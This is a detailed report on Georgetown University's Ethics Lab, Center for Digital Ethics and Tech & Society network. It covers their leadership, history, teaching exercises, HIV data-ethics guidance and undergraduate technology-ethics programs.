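# Georgetown's Ethics Lab, Center for Digital Ethics and Tech & Society Initiative

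## What the three bodies are and who leads them

Ethics Lab, the Center for Digital Ethics (CDE) and Tech & Society all work on the ethics of technology at Georgetown University, a Jesuit university in Washington, D.C. Ethics Lab is a small team that builds ethics courses and exercises and advises outside partners. The CDE is an interdisciplinary center for research, teaching and policy work on digital technology. Tech & Society is a network of ten Georgetown centers and programs, including Ethics Lab and the CDE. The philosopher Maggie Little founded and directs Ethics Lab, and Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, directs the CDE.

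Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Translating Ethics Into Action* describes Ethics Lab as a team of philosophers and designers. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Our Team* lists three people: Little, philosopher Joel de Lara and senior fellow Jason Farr. The Lab sits within the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which dates from 1971 and made its name in bioethics. Georgetown University's *Ethics Lab*, an entry in the university's global database, lists the Lab under the institute. The Kennedy Institute also oversees the Lab's design studio in Healy Hall, according to Georgetown University Library's *Ethics Lab, Kennedy Institute of Ethics*.

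The CDE is larger and looks more like an ordinary academic center. In August 2026, Georgetown Center for Digital Ethics' *People* listed five faculty leaders: DeNardis, the philosopher Will Fleisher, the technology-law scholar Meg Leta Jones, and the computer scientists Yoshi Kohno and Cal Newport. Another eighteen professors, including Little, are affiliate faculty, who have their main posts elsewhere and do not run the center. The leaders also have posts in other parts of the university. Georgetown University's *Assistant Professor* (2021), the advertisement for the center's first group of professors, offered each of them a tenure-line post in a department and a second appointment as research professor in the CDE.

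Tech & Society is looser than either. Georgetown Tech & Society uses the phrase "cross-campus ecosystem" for itself, and its members are of very different kinds. Georgetown Tech & Society's *Contributing Programs* includes policy centers, a master's program and the whole computer science department, with Ethics Lab and the CDE as separate entries. (The count has grown: the CDE's description of the network, in Georgetown Center for Digital Ethics' *Affiliated Programs & Networks*, gives seven members.)

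### How they came about

Sources disagree about when Ethics Lab began. *Ethics labs, ivory towers, and the philosophy of change* (2020), an article in the student magazine The Georgetown Voice, gives 2012. A co-founder's profile on Coroflot, a portfolio site for designers, gives 2013, and the Lab itself gives 2014. The Lab's own date is the safest. The earlier dates probably refer to trial courses. Little was director of the Kennedy Institute in those years and, according to Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Maggie Little*, oversaw experimental undergraduate courses there that borrowed methods from design studios.

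Georgetown University's undated news story *$3.6 Million Gift Creates Faculty Ethics Chair, Advances Kie's Ethics Lab* also mentions a pilot year and calls the Lab the institute's flagship initiative. The donors gave the $3.6 million in memory of Francis J. McNamara, Jr. Of that, $3 million endowed a faculty chair in ethics, and the rest went to the Lab's second phase. Little now holds the McNamara Chair of Philosophy. At that stage, the Lab's work was still close to bioethics. In one class, students weighed whether to have their own genomes tested, then designed a decision aid for the next semester's students, who would face the same choice.

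By 2019 the emphasis had moved toward digital technology, and not only at the Lab. In the Georgetown University blog post *Public Interest Technology*, Robert Groves, the provost (chief academic officer), had described a faculty network forming around "Digital Ethics and Governance", which drew on the Kennedy Institute and two technology centers at the law school. That faculty network looks like the forerunner of Tech & Society. Georgetown University's *Technology for Public Good, Reducing Harm Aim of New University Network*, which announced that Georgetown had co-founded a national network of universities, mentions a "new Initiative in Technology and Society". *Advance Public Interest Technology, Panel Says*, in the student newspaper The Hoya, dates the national network's launch to March 2019. Georgetown University's *Georgetown Hosts First Public Interest Technology University Network Conference*,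 published later that year, puts the start of Tech & Society in the spring. When the national network began, the CDE did not yet exist, but Ethics Lab was already running; the March announcement lists it among Georgetown's existing efforts.

In Georgetown University's *A Center on Digital Ethics*, the provost's office proposed modeling the CDE on the Kennedy Institute, which helped to found bioethics in the twentieth century. The institute's scholars wrote the field's basic text, ran intensive workshops every year and worked day to day inside health care organizations, helping to create both an academic field and a set of jobs. The new center would do the same for "digital ethics" by constructing theory, writing teaching material and giving practical guidance. Organizations would one day routinely have digital ethicists, just as hospitals have bioethicists.

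The questions for the new field concerned data and algorithms. What do the owners of personal data owe to the people whom the data describe? How can society stop algorithms from spreading inequality? The proposal rejected two extremes, destroying all personal data and opening all of it to the public, and looked for a way to use data for the common good while protecting privacy. It also sketched four areas of work:

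- privacy and the use of data for the common good
- artificial intelligence, equity and human autonomy
- the theoretical foundations of digital ethics
- the tracking of public attitudes to technology

The analogy with bioethics expressed an ambition more than a plan, since the proposal did not explain who would employ digital ethicists or what authority they would have. The proposal also departed from the Kennedy Institute's model. Philosophy had been the institute's base discipline, as Groves noted in Georgetown University's *A Network for Practical Ethics*. The new center was to bring philosophers together with computer scientists, lawyers, statisticians and social scientists from the start.

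The proposal is undated, but it announces a search for three professors, two of them in endowed posts, and the advertisement for those positions opened on 12 November 2021. Georgetown established the center in 2022. DeNardis arrived from American University that July for a new chair in Technology, Ethics, and Society, which an anonymous $10.5 million gift had made possible. She was first a research professor in the CDE (Georgetown University, *Laura DeNardis Named Director of the Center for Digital Ethics*) and became its director in 2023. The provost's office announced her as the "inaugural" director (Georgetown Center for Digital Ethics, *Laura DeNardis, PhD appointed inaugural director of the Center for Digital Ethics*), so Little cannot have directed the CDE before her.

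### The posts that Little and DeNardis hold

| Body | Maggie Little | Laura DeNardis |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Lab | Founder and director | No post listed |
| Center for Digital Ethics | Affiliate faculty | Director since 2023 |
| Tech & Society | Founding co-chair, later chair; now a steering committee member | Steering committee member |
| Kennedy Institute of Ethics | Senior research scholar; former director | No post listed |
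| Endowed chair | McNamara Chair of Philosophy | Chair in Technology, Ethics, and Society |

Georgetown University's *Leading the conversation on technology, ethics, and society* (2026) calls DeNardis the CDE's founding director, and a news item of 26 August 2026 in Emergent Ethics Network's *All News and Announcements* still lists her as director. Her background is in internet governance. She was executive director of the Yale Information Society Project and later faculty director of the Internet Governance Lab at American University. Her best-known books are about the politics of technical infrastructure. She is also a professor in Communication, Culture & Technology, a Georgetown master's program.

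Little's background is in moral philosophy and medicine, and her research covers reproduction, clinical trials and, more recently, data ethics. Her title at Tech & Society has changed over time. She was a founding co-chair, and The Hoya still called her co-chair in April 2024. An undated earlier version of Georgetown Tech & Society's *People* lists her as chair. Nextgov's *Georgetown leverages ex-fed tech experts with new fellowship program* (June 2025) described Lynn Overmann as the incoming chair. Overmann is executive director of the Beeck Center for Social Impact + Innovation, a Georgetown center that works on digital government.

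By August 2026 the network's core team consisted of Overmann, managing director Katie Evans, Kohno and four student assistants. Little, the founding co-chair, no longer held that office or belonged to the core team, but she kept her seat on the steering committee.

No source shows that Little had a formal role in the CDE before 2023, though she might have helped to plan it, since the center was modeled on an institute she had once directed. The provost's proposal refers to "a set of faculty" who believed in the new field but names none of them. The 2021 advertisement describes the search committee only by its six disciplines, one of which is philosophy. In his post on practical ethics, Groves named the leaders of three centers in the Emergent Ethics Network, a separate group of four Georgetown ethics centers, but named no leader for the fourth, the CDE. A later fundraising report, Georgetown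 University's *Technology, Ethics, and Society Program*, credits the CDE's launch to faculty leaders of the undergraduate program in that subject, "including DeNardis", but doesn't name the others.

The best evidence on whether Margaret Little helped found the Center for Digital Ethics (CDE) is probably the center's own biography of her, *Margaret Little*. It says that she founded Ethics Lab and was a founding co-chair of Tech & Society, but it doesn't mention a part in founding the CDE, which would belong in the same list. A 2024 copy of the center's *People* already lists her among the affiliates.

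Informal involvement still seems quite likely. Little was a leader of Tech & Society when the center took shape, and she shared the provost's aim. On Ethics Lab's website, she describes Georgetown as helping to "found the field of digital ethics", though she says this as director of Ethics Lab and about the university as a whole.

### The shared steering committee

Little and DeNardis meet formally on the Tech & Society steering committee. In August 2026 Georgetown Tech & Society's *People* listed twelve members. Besides the two directors they were:

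- Meg Leta Jones and Yoshi Kohno, both faculty leaders of the CDE
- Alissa Cooper, Knight-Georgetown Institute
- Arun Gupta, who teaches entrepreneurship and advises the provost
- Paul Ohm and Natalie Roisman, Institute for Technology Law & Policy
- Lynn Overmann, Beeck Center
- Amy O'Hara, Massive Data Institute
- Helen Toner, Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- Emily Tucker, Center on Privacy & Technology

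Three of the CDE's five faculty leaders therefore sit on the committee, and Ohm and Little are CDE affiliates. Ethics Lab has only one current team member there, Little. The people with CDE ties should not be counted as its delegates, however. Jones, for example, chairs Communication, Culture & Technology, which is itself a member of the network.

Most seats seem to go to whoever leads a member program. On the earlier list, Dewey Murdick held a seat as head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Lisa Singh held one as director of the Massive Data Institute. Toner and O'Hara now lead those two programs and have taken their places on the committee. There are exceptions, since Gupta leads none of the member programs and DeNardis was on the committee before she became director of the CDE. Still, the pattern suggests that Little and DeNardis sit together because each runs a unit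 that belongs to the network.

The arrangement gives the two directors a regular reason to talk. Tech & Society exists to connect its members and help them work together, so the committee is an obvious place to notice that two units are planning similar courses or could share an event. In 2024 Jones was both core faculty at the CDE and a faculty fellow at Ethics Lab, which is a closer tie between the two units than a committee seat. Kohno's place on the core team gives a CDE leader a part in running the network, a role Little has since given up. Little and DeNardis have both served on the steering council of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies information and technology policy. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Steering Council* describes that body as a voluntary group of advisers.

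The steering committee's published list gives names and job titles but mentions no power to hire a member's staff, approve its courses or spend its money. The lines of authority that Georgetown's documents do indicate are separate. The provost's office appointed DeNardis, while Ethics Lab falls under the Kennedy Institute.

Budgets are harder to trace because donors have paid for much of the work in both units, and a gift to one can easily look like a gift to "technology ethics" in general. Little told The Georgetown Voice in 2020 that the Lab's funding was "all soft money," meaning that the Lab relied on donations and its plans depended on fundraising. An outsider can't tell from a committee seat alongside DeNardis whether that has changed.

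## How the work is divided between Ethics Lab and the Center for Digital Ethics

Georgetown appears to have published no agreement dividing the work between Ethics Lab and the CDE, so the best guide is what each unit does. Ethics Lab mostly develops class exercises with professors, and workshops and guidance with outside organizations. The CDE mostly brings together professors who already have their own research programs and gives them events and a public platform. The Lab has spent years advising outside bodies and the CDE oversees degree programs, so it is only partly accurate to call the Lab the teaching unit and the CDE the research unit.

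| | Ethics Lab | Center for Digital Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| People | A team of three | Five faculty leaders, eighteen affiliates and two staff |
| Method | Exercises and workshops designed jointly with a host | Research by individual professors, plus talks and conferences |
| Subjects | Technology, health and the environment | Digital technology |
| Main output | Courses, class exercises, guidance documents | Scholarship, policy commentary, public events |
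| Outside partners | Foundations, companies, a museum, a development bank | University of Pennsylvania; guest speakers from politics and industry |

### How Ethics Lab builds an exercise

The Lab's signature method is embedded ethics, which means teaching ethics inside a technical or professional course instead of in a separate one. Ethics Lab justifies the method on the ground that a single ethics class isn't enough, and that the subject has to run through a student's whole major. Ethics Lab's *Embedded Ethics Program* and the Lab's accounts of individual classes show roughly how it works:

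1. The Lab's philosophers and designers pair up with the professor who teaches the course.
2. Together they design an exercise around something already on the syllabus.
3. The professor and a Lab philosopher lead the session jointly.
4. Later sessions in the same semester build on the first.

Little hoped that professors would eventually run the ethics sessions without the Lab, according to Georgetown University's *Ethics to Become Key Part of Georgetown Computer Science Curriculum*.

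In January 2020, for example, Elizabeth Edenberg, then the Lab's senior ethicist, co-led a session of Introduction to Algorithms with the course's teacher, Cal Newport, who is now one of the CDE's faculty leaders. According to Ethics Lab's *What Makes a Good Algorithm?*, students first listed on their own whatever they thought made an algorithm good. In small groups, they then sorted their ideas into scientific, legal, ethical and social considerations. After a discussion, the groups asked which considerations mattered most to the computer scientists who design an algorithm, to the people whose data it uses, and to society at large.

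Students thought safety mattered to all three. Edenberg pressed them on this, since something that keeps one person safe might harm society. Newport then pointed out that in computer science, "safety" is a technical term for a well-defined property of an algorithm. An algorithm can have that property and still be unsafe in the ordinary sense. The word "bias" was also ambiguous. Some students used it to mean that an algorithm could lead to discrimination. Another pointed out that an algorithm could be biased in the sense of being inaccurate, which could do damage without discriminating against anyone.

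The session shows why the Lab wants two teachers in the room. Teaching alone, a philosopher might not have known the technical meaning of safety, and a computer scientist might not have asked whose safety was at stake.

Other exercises ask students to design something. In November 2019, pairs of students in Mark Maloof's Introduction to Artificial Intelligence proposed a tool to help Georgetown's admissions office. They had to state its objective, decide how much of the process it would handle, and choose and rank the applicant traits it would consider. Ethics Lab's *Students Discuss Algorithm Design* reports that the pairs disagreed about the objective. Some wanted to shrink the pool quickly, while others wanted to give rejected applicants a second look or find the strongest candidates within each demographic group. Several students distrusted AI judgments about qualities such as grit but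 felt comfortable with test scores. Maloof replied that SAT scores tend to be higher in wealthier ZIP codes, so even this seemingly simple number involved social questions.

The method also works outside computer science. In spring 2022 the Lab ran a stakeholder mapping exercise for Design for Democracy, a course in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. Students mapped the people and institutions around a problem, asking who felt its effects and who held power. The instructor, Kyla Fullenwider, had previously run a simpler version late in the course. She moved it earlier, she explains in Ethics Lab's *“Design for Democracy” students interrogate relationships of power, vulnerability, and trust*, so that the answers could shape students' research before they started on solutions.

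### The Mozilla project and the Lab's reach

Newport's and Maloof's classes belonged to a joint project of the Lab and the computer science department. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, paid for the project through its Responsible Computer Science Challenge. From autumn 2019 the project covered those two courses and Ray Essick's Advanced Programming. Ethics Lab's *Mozilla Responsible CS Grant* describes a second stage, in which the team worked with faculty at other universities.

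That second stage tested whether an exercise would work outside Georgetown. The Lab sent out two exercises from Essick's course. One, on the design of human-computer interfaces, aims to rid students of the idea that there is a universal user. A student who had used Wikipedia for at least ten years admitted never having considered how someone with a visual impairment would navigate it. According to Ethics Lab's *Responsible CS exercise "Inclusive HCI" now available!*, computer science faculty at Wellesley College and Prairie View A&M University gave positive feedback and suggested changes, and the Lab then released an updated version for anyone to download.

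The Lab held back the second exercise, which uses a fictional job site called Linked Recruiter, because it needed more work. Students draw sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between users and parts of a system, and consider whose interests each design choice serves. In Ethics Lab's *Ethics in the Details*, students consider a feature that ranks résumés for employers and quickly realize that the ranking could reproduce inequalities of race, class and gender.

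Ethics Lab's embedded program started in 2017 with a gift from Chandler and Paul Tagliabue. It had reached about 350 students in 25 classes, according to Georgetown's 2019 announcement of the Mozilla grant. Ethics Lab later reported totals of over 30 faculty partners and over 650 students, plus nearly 20 outside organizations in three years. It last edited those totals in August 2020, according to its website's sitemap.

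The totals count participants but don't measure what they learned, and they are a poor guide to how much the Lab does now. The Lab announced a new professor of design and creative pedagogy in 2021 and another in 2023, but neither is on the current team of three, and no one on that team has a design title. Putting two teachers in one classroom takes a lot of staff time, so the Lab probably can't run as many embedded sessions as it once did. Sharing exercises with other universities is one way to work within that limit.

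### Advice to outside organizations

The Lab uses much the same workshop format with outside partners. Ethics Lab's *Real-World Collaborations* describes a 2018 session with Harvard's Privacy Tools Project, whose computer scientists were working on ways to analyze large datasets without exposing individuals. Participants explored how much useful information a dataset loses as its privacy protection gets stronger. The Lab also worked with Inter-American Development Bank staff to examine proposed uses of AI in international development. It ran a design workshop for the Smithsonian in which Washington-area teenagers helped develop a mobile companion to an exhibition on girlhood.

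These projects extend well beyond digital technology. The Lab has worked with patient advocates and a drug company on supporting pregnant women through a clinical trial for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder. It also describes working with Georgetown's Earth Commons to build ethics into a degree in environment and sustainability. The Lab's listed funders are the Gates Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Schmidt Futures and Mozilla.

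The most detailed example of the Lab's outside work is its guidance on using big data and AI in HIV programs. These programs need to know where to send testing units and which patients may stop taking their medication. Population surveys are slow and expensive, and countries may run them only once every five years, so health agencies have become interested in data from phones, apps and medical records. Little led the project with Charles Holmes of Georgetown's Center for Innovation in Global Health, and the Gates Foundation funded it. They held three remote workshops with 18 people from six countries, including health officials, data scientists and people living with HIV. This working group set out its results in *Recommendations on the Ethical Use of Novel HIV Data & Analytics* (2024).

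The group worked from five scenarios that resembled projects already under way or under discussion. In one, researchers would recruit volunteers, at HIV clinics and elsewhere, who would report their HIV status, answer a survey on sexual behavior and share their phone metadata (the times, places and numbers of their calls and texts). The researchers would then use a machine-learning model to look for patterns associated with a high risk of infection. If they found any, the phone company would apply the model to every SIM card in the country, give each card a risk score and tell the health authority where high-scoring phones cluster.

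The group put this scheme at the intrusive end of the scale because phone users would not have chosen to take part, and tracking a phone's location comes close to tracking its owner. It reached this view even though nobody would read any messages and the health authority would receive only a list of places. The group was less concerned about privacy in another scenario, which would search the text of public Twitter posts, because those users had at least set their accounts to public.

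The group also identified the risk that analysis can create sensitive information even if the original data are harmless. In the phone scenario, every SIM card would end up with an HIV risk score. In the scenarios that analyze text, software might tag someone's record with "transactional sex" or "engages in IV drug use", both of which are crimes in many places.

The guidance ends with seven requirements for researchers and HIV programs and a set of recommendations for funders. Several are quite demanding:

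- Programs need an ethics review before launch, just as research does. A study covers a limited group who have consented, while a national program may collect everyone's data indefinitely without asking.
- Research isn't worth doing if the program it would lead to is unjustified.
- Developers should consider giving up some accuracy for a model whose workings people can understand, and should not use models they cannot audit.
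- A line in an app's terms and conditions doesn't count as telling the public.

The group had no solution for informed consent. Its members doubted that people could understand what a model might infer about them well enough to agree to it, and they called for more research. But they advised against asking for permanent consent and suggested checking back with participants as their circumstances change.

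The first of the seven requirements is to consider ethics while a project is still an idea. Fullenwider's students did this when they mapped stakeholders before looking for solutions, so the Lab teaches the same approach it recommends to health agencies.

The guidance is dated May 2024, and the Lab had announced it on its website by February 2025. The O'Neill Institute (2025), Georgetown's center for health law, published it in October 2025. The Lab co-hosted a webinar the day after publication for officials, civil society leaders and people living with HIV, according to Georgetown Center for Innovation in Global Health's *Webinar Recap*. The recommendations have no legal force, so their effect depends on whether funders and health ministries adopt them.

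### The CDE's research and events

The CDE has far more professors than the Lab, from a wider spread of fields. Its leaders' fields include computer science, communication and philosophy, and its listed affiliates include at least seven computer scientists, five law professors and a professor of English. Fleisher and Little seem to be the only philosophers among its leaders and affiliates, so philosophy is a small part of the CDE, though it is the core discipline at Ethics Lab.

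The Center for Digital Ethics' *Ideas, Pedagogy and Community* lists four research areas: ways of intervening in computer science, the overlap between computing and law, technology's role in a good life, and technology at the local and global scale. These are broader than the four areas in the provost's original proposal, and none of their titles mentions AI, which the proposal named. They look more like descriptions of the center's professors' existing work than a joint research agenda.

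The same document lists fellowships for people from any industry, executive education, student internships, a conference and an advisory group in which industry leaders would write guidelines for ethical conduct. Some of these may be goals rather than existing programs. The document calls the conference "annual" and then "biannual", and the training it mentions for congressional staff belongs to the law school.

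The center runs the annual Penn-Georgetown Digital Ethics Workshop with the University of Pennsylvania. The center's *Announcements* lists the second workshop for 29 and 30 March 2024 in Philadelphia. The workshop gives the center an academic partner outside Georgetown, while most of the Lab's outside partners are organizations with a practical problem to solve.

The center's recent activity on AI has mostly been commentary and events. In 2025 Jones published op-eds on state regulation of AI and on AI in schools, according to the Emergent Ethics Network. That February the center hosted Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, for a conversation about AI policy, and in March it co-sponsored a session called "AI Incidents and Hazards". In March 2026 it hosted events on robotics and AI during Tech & Society Week, the network's annual series. In early 2025 DeNardis worked mostly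 on the security of space systems, and she served on a Council on Foreign Relations task force that reported on the subject that February.

None of the ten notices that the center posted between January and August 2025 announces a research paper on AI. The notices probably understate the research, because professors usually publish under their own names and through their departments. But they suggest that the center does more to give scholars an audience than to run research projects as a team. *Georgetown Awards Early-Career Professors With Grants To Explore AI, Digital Ethics* (Djajapranata, 2026) announced Magis Prizes of $100,000 and research leave for three professors. The university made those awards, so they aren't evidence of the center's output, even if a winner has a post there.

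The HIV guidance is the clearest recent example of AI work involving a CDE leader. Fleisher was on the 18-member working group, with the CDE as his affiliation. Lisa Singh, a CDE affiliate, was also a member, though she represented Georgetown's Massive Data Institute.

### Where the two overlap

The Lab helped run the HIV project, and Fleisher took part as an expert. People from both units worked on one document, but the project wasn't a joint effort of the two units.

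Much of the other overlap predates the CDE, which Georgetown established in 2022. Newport and Maloof taught with the Lab in 2019 and 2020, and Nitin Vaidya, now also a CDE affiliate, chaired the computer science department when it became the Lab's partner in the Mozilla project. The Lab also has a fellows program, begun in October 2020, for professors from elsewhere in the university. Jones and Singh were both fellows, and according to the Lab, Singh designed an exercise with its team for her data science courses.

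Both units work on AI, data and privacy. The Lab does most of the work on health and the environment, and the CDE does most of the work on cybersecurity, technology law and internet governance.

The Lab and the CDE could most easily interfere with each other when advising outside organizations. The CDE's proposed advisory group and executive education would serve companies and policymakers, and the Lab already runs workshops for similar audiences. The Lab has done such work for longer, but the CDE has many more experts to call on. A company that wanted help with an AI product could reasonably approach either.

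## Joint teaching on technology, ethics and AI

Ethics Lab and the CDE have worked together most closely on undergraduate teaching. Georgetown's Technology, Ethics, and Society (TES) programs are a minor, a computer science major and a concentration, which is a short set of extra courses for students in the ordinary computer science degrees. The Lab helped develop the programs and tested courses for them, and DeNardis now oversees them as director of the CDE.

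### How TES began

Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Fall '21 Course Offerings* (2021) lists only two courses, Introduction to Ethics and Social Media & Democracy. Little said that faculty and students had been asking for courses on technology and ethics for four years, and that early ones were always oversubscribed. One student in Data Ethics told her that everybody in computer science should have to take it.

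In January 2022 Georgetown announced the $10.5 million gift that created DeNardis's chair. The donors, an alumna and her husband, divided the money three ways, according to Georgetown University's *$10.5M gift supports efforts to prepare ethical technologists and policymakers*:

- $5 million for the chair
- $5 million for an endowed scholarship fund
- $500,000 for Ethics Lab, to pilot the new programs and deliver five courses that would count toward them

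The Lab therefore received less than 5 percent of the gift. Its share also seems to have been money to spend, while the chair and the scholarships are permanently endowed. A 2026 Georgetown University report to donors credits the launch of TES to a $500,000 gift from an anonymous alumnus who worked as a technology executive in Silicon Valley. The matching sums suggest this is the same money, though the two descriptions of the donor differ slightly.

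The Hoya (2022) reported shortly before the programs opened that they grew out of Tech & Society. Meg Leta Jones helped design them. Little wanted computer science and humanities students to study some of the same problems together. The Lab also held discussions with current students, parents and alumni working in technology and policy. Its student fellows suggested classroom ideas and advised on publicizing the new major.

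The first students could enroll in fall 2022. In its 2026 profile of DeNardis, Georgetown University credits her, as CDE director, with overseeing both the launch and the growth of TES. The claim about the launch is imprecise, because she arrived only in July 2022, when Little, Jones and their colleagues must already have done most of the design work. Most of the growth has happened during her tenure.

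### The minor, course by course

The minor requires six courses, for a total of 18 credits. Undergraduates in the College of Arts & Sciences, the School of Foreign Service, and the nursing and business schools can apply. Admission depends on interest in the subject, grades and service to the Georgetown community. The requirements below come from the latest university bulletin, Georgetown University's *Technology, Ethics & Society Minor*, and the last column draws on the Lab's course lists.

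| Requirement | Courses that meet it | Ethics Lab's part |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction (3 credits) | Intro to Tech, Ethics, and Society | A Lab philosopher taught it in 2022; the Lab hosted it in 2024 |
| One course in digital ethics (3 credits) | Data Ethics; Ethical Challenges of AI; Social Media and Democracy; Ethics of AI and Health; Ethics of Privacy; History of Ethics | Lab staff have taught the first four |
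| One course in law or policy (3 credits) | Global Cyber Policy; Digital Law & Policy; Emerging Tech Policy; Intellectual Property; International and Comparative Privacy & Surveillance | None under these titles |
| Three electives (9 credits) | Chosen from a list on the TES website; an introductory computer science course can replace one | None on the published list |

The bulletin's listing of "History of Ethics" (PHIL 2204) is probably a clerical error. Georgetown University's *Tech, Ethics & Society Minor*, an earlier version of the same entry, lists PHIL 2104, which the TES website identifies as Ethics of Technology. Students planning the minor should check with the program before registering for History of Ethics.

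The Lab's influence is clearest in the ethics requirement, where its staff have taught four of the six options. A fifth Lab course, Design Justice & Technology, met the requirement in 2022 but is no longer listed. The policy requirement has closer ties to the CDE's leaders. Four of its five courses belong to Communication, Culture & Technology, where Jones and DeNardis both have posts, and DeNardis developed a course on global cyber policy. A student could therefore study ethics with a Lab philosopher and policy with the director of the CDE.

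The electives come from all over the university. The list on the TES website includes Death in the Digital Age from the English department, Children and Technology from psychology, and Technology and Intelligence from the School of Foreign Service. Students can also propose courses that aren't on the list.

### The computer science major and the concentration

The major, called Computer Science, Ethics, and Society, is a modified version of Georgetown's Bachelor of Arts in computer science. It replaces some of the technical courses with the TES introduction, a course in digital ethics, a course in law or policy, two TES electives and a senior capstone project. The requirements in Georgetown University's *Computer Science* give these totals:

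| Degree | Computer science courses | Mathematics courses | Ethics and policy courses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor of Science | 14 | 5 | 0 | 19 |
| Bachelor of Arts | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Computer Science, Ethics, and Society | 7 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

(Students in the ethics major can swap one TES elective for an eighth computer science course.)

The computer science department describes the ethics major's technical training as equal to that of the ordinary Bachelor of Arts. That seems generous, since students take three fewer computer science courses and two fewer in mathematics, with probability and statistics replacing calculus. They still study data structures and algorithms, which go well beyond simple programming. But the major suits a future technology lawyer or policy adviser better than someone who wants to do graduate research in computer science. The department recommends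 the Bachelor of Science for graduate study and lists law school as a typical next step for students in the ethics major.

The major also leaves out Advanced Programming, one of the courses in the Lab's Mozilla project, but keeps Introduction to Algorithms, which was another.

The concentration is for computer science students who want to keep their full technical degree. They add three courses: the TES introduction, one elective, and a course in either digital ethics or law and policy. A student who chooses law and policy could take the introduction as their only philosophy course in the concentration.

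In April 2026, nearly four academic years after the launch, the three programs had 80 students in total. Georgetown hasn't published a figure for each program, but a student told The Hoya in 2026 that the minor was "pretty popular".

The philosophy courses reach well beyond those 80 students. Everyone in the College must take two philosophy courses, one of them in ethics. Georgetown University's *Computer Science, AB* shows that any philosophy course numbered 2000 to 2499 can meet the ethics requirement if the student has already taken an introduction to general philosophy. The TES introduction and all of the Lab's AI courses fall in that range, so a history major could take Ethical Challenges of AI to meet the ethics requirement without joining TES.

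### How staff and courses moved

Jason Farr, then a postdoctoral fellow, taught the introductory course in the semester before TES opened. In fall 2022 he taught Ethical Challenges of AI, one of three Lab courses that counted toward the new programs, according to Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Fall '22 Course Offerings* (2022). By fall 2023 he had turned to environmental ethics. By then the Lab was helping to build a new degree in environment and sustainability, so it may have been repeating what it had done for TES.

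The philosopher Shannon Brick moved from the Lab to TES. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Fall '23 Course Offerings* (2023) lists Brick as a Lab postdoctoral fellow teaching Ethical Challenges of AI. By Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Spring '24 Course Offerings*, Brick was a TES assistant professor teaching the required introduction in the Lab's studio. Brick is now associate director of TES and has a teaching post in Communication, Culture & Technology, according to Georgetown University's *Shannon Brick*.

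Brick's move affects how to read the Lab's statement that it "continues to deliver signature courses" for TES. The introduction is the only course that all three programs require, but it does not appear in the Lab's lists for fall 2022, spring 2023 or fall 2023. It reappeared in 2024, when the Lab advertised it among its own courses as a partnership with TES, but by then Brick worked for TES. The Lab provided the room and had employed Brick until recently, which is a real contribution but smaller than staffing the course.

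Much the same has happened to Ethical Challenges of AI. The Lab introduced it as a new course in 2022, and Farr, Brick and Minji Jang, another postdoctoral fellow, each taught it for the Lab between 2022 and 2024. In mid-2026 Georgetown University's *How Georgetown Is Preparing Students to be Leaders in AI* described it as Will Fleisher's class and didn't mention the Lab. Fleisher, a CDE leader, may have taught it alongside the Lab's staff or taken it over.

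In Georgetown University's *Academic Programs*, the CDE presents TES as one of its own programs, though TES formally belongs to the College of Arts & Sciences. TES also draws on other members of Tech & Society. In fall 2026 it invited students to informal talks with Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology about AI safety careers, and with Stevie Glaberson of the Center on Privacy & Technology about privacy law. Georgetown University's *Welcome to Technology, Ethics and Society* also advertised a discussion with the journalist Garrison Lovely about *Obsolete*, his book on the AI industry.

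### Ethics Lab's AI courses

The Lab has taught two courses devoted to AI. One, Ethical Challenges of AI, began with very general questions. According to the 2022 and 2023 course descriptions, students would consider whether AI was a force for good and what it would mean to flourish as a human being once AI was everywhere. They would also practice ordinary philosophical skills, such as restating an opponent's argument fairly.

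The description in Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Fall '24 Course Offerings* (2024), when Jang taught the course, is much more specific. The course covered whether a lender or a court should rely on an algorithm whose workings nobody can explain, and who is responsible if a hospital's software recommends the wrong treatment. It also covered self-driving cars that must choose between passengers and pedestrians, weapons that select their own targets, robots that care for the elderly, AI consciousness, and whether it is permissible to try to build superintelligent systems that could endanger humanity. No other Lab course description deals with AI systems as possible holders of rights.

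Ethics of AI & Health, which started in fall 2023, is closer to the Kennedy Institute's traditional subject. Joel de Lara taught it in both semesters of 2024. Students look at algorithms that diagnose illness, devices that track people's health and software that guides surgeons. They weigh the promise of cheaper and more personal care against biased algorithms, surveillance and the loss of human contact. The readings come from bioethics, political philosophy, feminist theory and critical race theory. By fall 2024 the course also counted toward Georgetown's medical humanities program, so future doctors could take it alongside TES students.

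The Lab's courses use the same teaching method as its embedded exercises. According to Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Courses*, every course includes creative exercises throughout the semester and a team project that applies ethics to a practical problem. Social Media & Democracy, for instance, uses the idea of "affordances" from design, meaning the actions a product makes easy or difficult for its users.

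The Lab doesn't appear to have announced any courses for 2025 or 2026. In April 2026, the newest course notice on its blog was for fall 2024, though the Lab may have stopped updating its website. Jang is no longer on the Lab's team, and neither is Kate Wojtkiewicz, who taught Data Ethics and Social Media & Democracy. Ethics of AI & Health is the Lab's AI course most likely to have continued under its staff, because De Lara is still on the team and the course is still in the bulletin.

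### The College's AI certificate

Georgetown's newest undergraduate program on the subject is a certificate in artificial intelligence, which the College of Arts & Sciences announced on 17 March 2026 and opened that fall. It takes nine credits, half as many as the TES minor. Students choose one course from each of three areas, as Georgetown University's *Certificate in Artificial Intelligence* explains:

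- The Problem of AI covers ethics, politics, governance and what AI means for human identity.
- The Science of AI covers how the systems work and where they fail.
- The Applications of AI covers the practical use of AI tools in a discipline or profession, including when not to use them.

Sue Lorenson, the College's vice dean for undergraduate education, defended this structure in The Hoya. She argued that students who take only the ethics course may not know enough to judge the technical claims under criticism, while those who take only the science course may never ask whether a system should exist. By that reasoning, the TES minor has a gap, because students can complete it without taking any computer science. The certificate requires a course on how AI works, though a single course is a thin technical foundation, and the College doesn't intend the certificate to train people to build AI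 systems.

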